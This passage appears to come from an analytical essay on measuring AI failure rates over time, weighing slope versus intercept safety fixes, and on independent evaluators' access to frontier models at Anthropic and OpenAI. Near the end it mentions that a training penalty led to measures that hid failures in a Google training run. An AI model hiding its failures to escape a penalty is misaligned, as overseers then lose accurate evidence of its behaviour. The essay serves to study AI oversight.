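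| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| 12 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.50 |
| 24 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 0.80 |

The fix prevents the same 0.8% a month throughout, like a reduction in Makeham's constant, γ. But the total hazard rate grows 16-fold over two years instead of fourfold, because only the growing part of the hazard remains. An evaluator who credited only lower slopes would conclude that a useful fix had made matters worse. One who extrapolated from the first month would expect the 80% reduction to last. Recording the route of each failure avoids both mistakes.

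### What outside evaluators need

To track a failure rate for a year, evaluators need repeated access to a model, not just a single visit before its release. They need the same test cases each time, counts of both tasks and failures, access to older versions of the model, and permission to switch safeguards off in a test environment.

Developers have begun to offer longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal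 AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. It also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research calls its arrangement a pilot. Delays matter more when risk grows quickly. If the hazard rate doubles every six months, it will have risen by 41% by the time the public reads a result that was delayed by three months.

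METR's reviews of Anthropic show the benefits of returning to the same question. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used a version of the report that included five passages redacted from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

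The public could check little of the evidence behind METR's related assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

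Evaluators could ease this problem by publishing ratios and their intervals, even when the underlying records have to stay private. A result such as "the failure rate fell by half, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.73" reveals little about how a company trained its model, so the company has less reason to redact it.

Gyges (2026) takes a much harsher view of the arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

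METR's finding about the warning threshold shows that it can publish an unwelcome conclusion. Its resources are also growing, with about $71 million in reported funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. But neither fact resolves Gyges's objection about authority. An evaluator who loses access after the first measurement window cannot estimate the slope, and a company could end access just when the second window was likely to show bad results. A guaranteed term of at least two windows would help, as would requiring the evaluator to disclose any early end to access.

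Deeper access also creates a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026 in which attackers stole a key to public models and probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' internal data would be a more attractive target.

### Whether slope changes deserve more credit

Slope changes could deserve more credit because their benefit grows over time, but only if the danger lasts long enough. Suppose the hazard rate doubles every six months. The table shows how much a slope change must lengthen that doubling time to prevent as much total hazard as halving α.

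| Danger lasts | Doubling time needed to match a halved α |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 53 months |
| 18 months | 13 months |
| 24 months | 9.5 months |
| 36 months | 7.7 months |
| 48 months | 7.1 months |

If the danger lasts a year, a slope change has to stop almost all growth to match the effect of halving α. If it lasts four years, lengthening the doubling time by only 18% is enough. Someone who expects a short dangerous period that ends with much safer systems should therefore prefer reliable intercept shifts, including ones that last only as long as that period.

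Uncertainty about how long the danger will last tends to favour slope changes, because a long period carries far more risk. In the earlier worked example, one intervention halves α and the other lengthens the doubling time from six months to eight. If the danger lasts 12 months, halving α makes the probability of failure 0.8 percentage points lower than the slope change does. If it lasts 48 months, the slope change makes it 15.2 points lower than halving α does. An evaluator who thinks these are the only two possibilities should prefer the slope change if the longer one has more than about a 5% chance.

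This calculation assumes that the slope change is real and will continue for four years, which is hard to establish. If the change has a 50% chance of being real, the expected probability of failure by month 48 is 70.3%, compared with 66.8% if α is certain to be halved. The slope change is the better choice only if its chance of being real is above about 59%. The failures that matter most are rare, so an evaluator might never collect enough evidence to justify that much confidence.

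Developers will be tempted to promise long-term benefits that nobody can check for years if evaluators give extra credit for slope changes, but if evaluators reward only quick reductions, developers will favour temporary cuts, or measures that hide failures as the penalty did in Google's training run. An evaluator could address both problems by giving provisional credit for the reduction measured so far, and adding credit for a lower slope only as later windows confirm it. This rule will at first undervalue research with slow but growing benefits, so funders who can wait may reasonably give such research more weight than the evaluator does.
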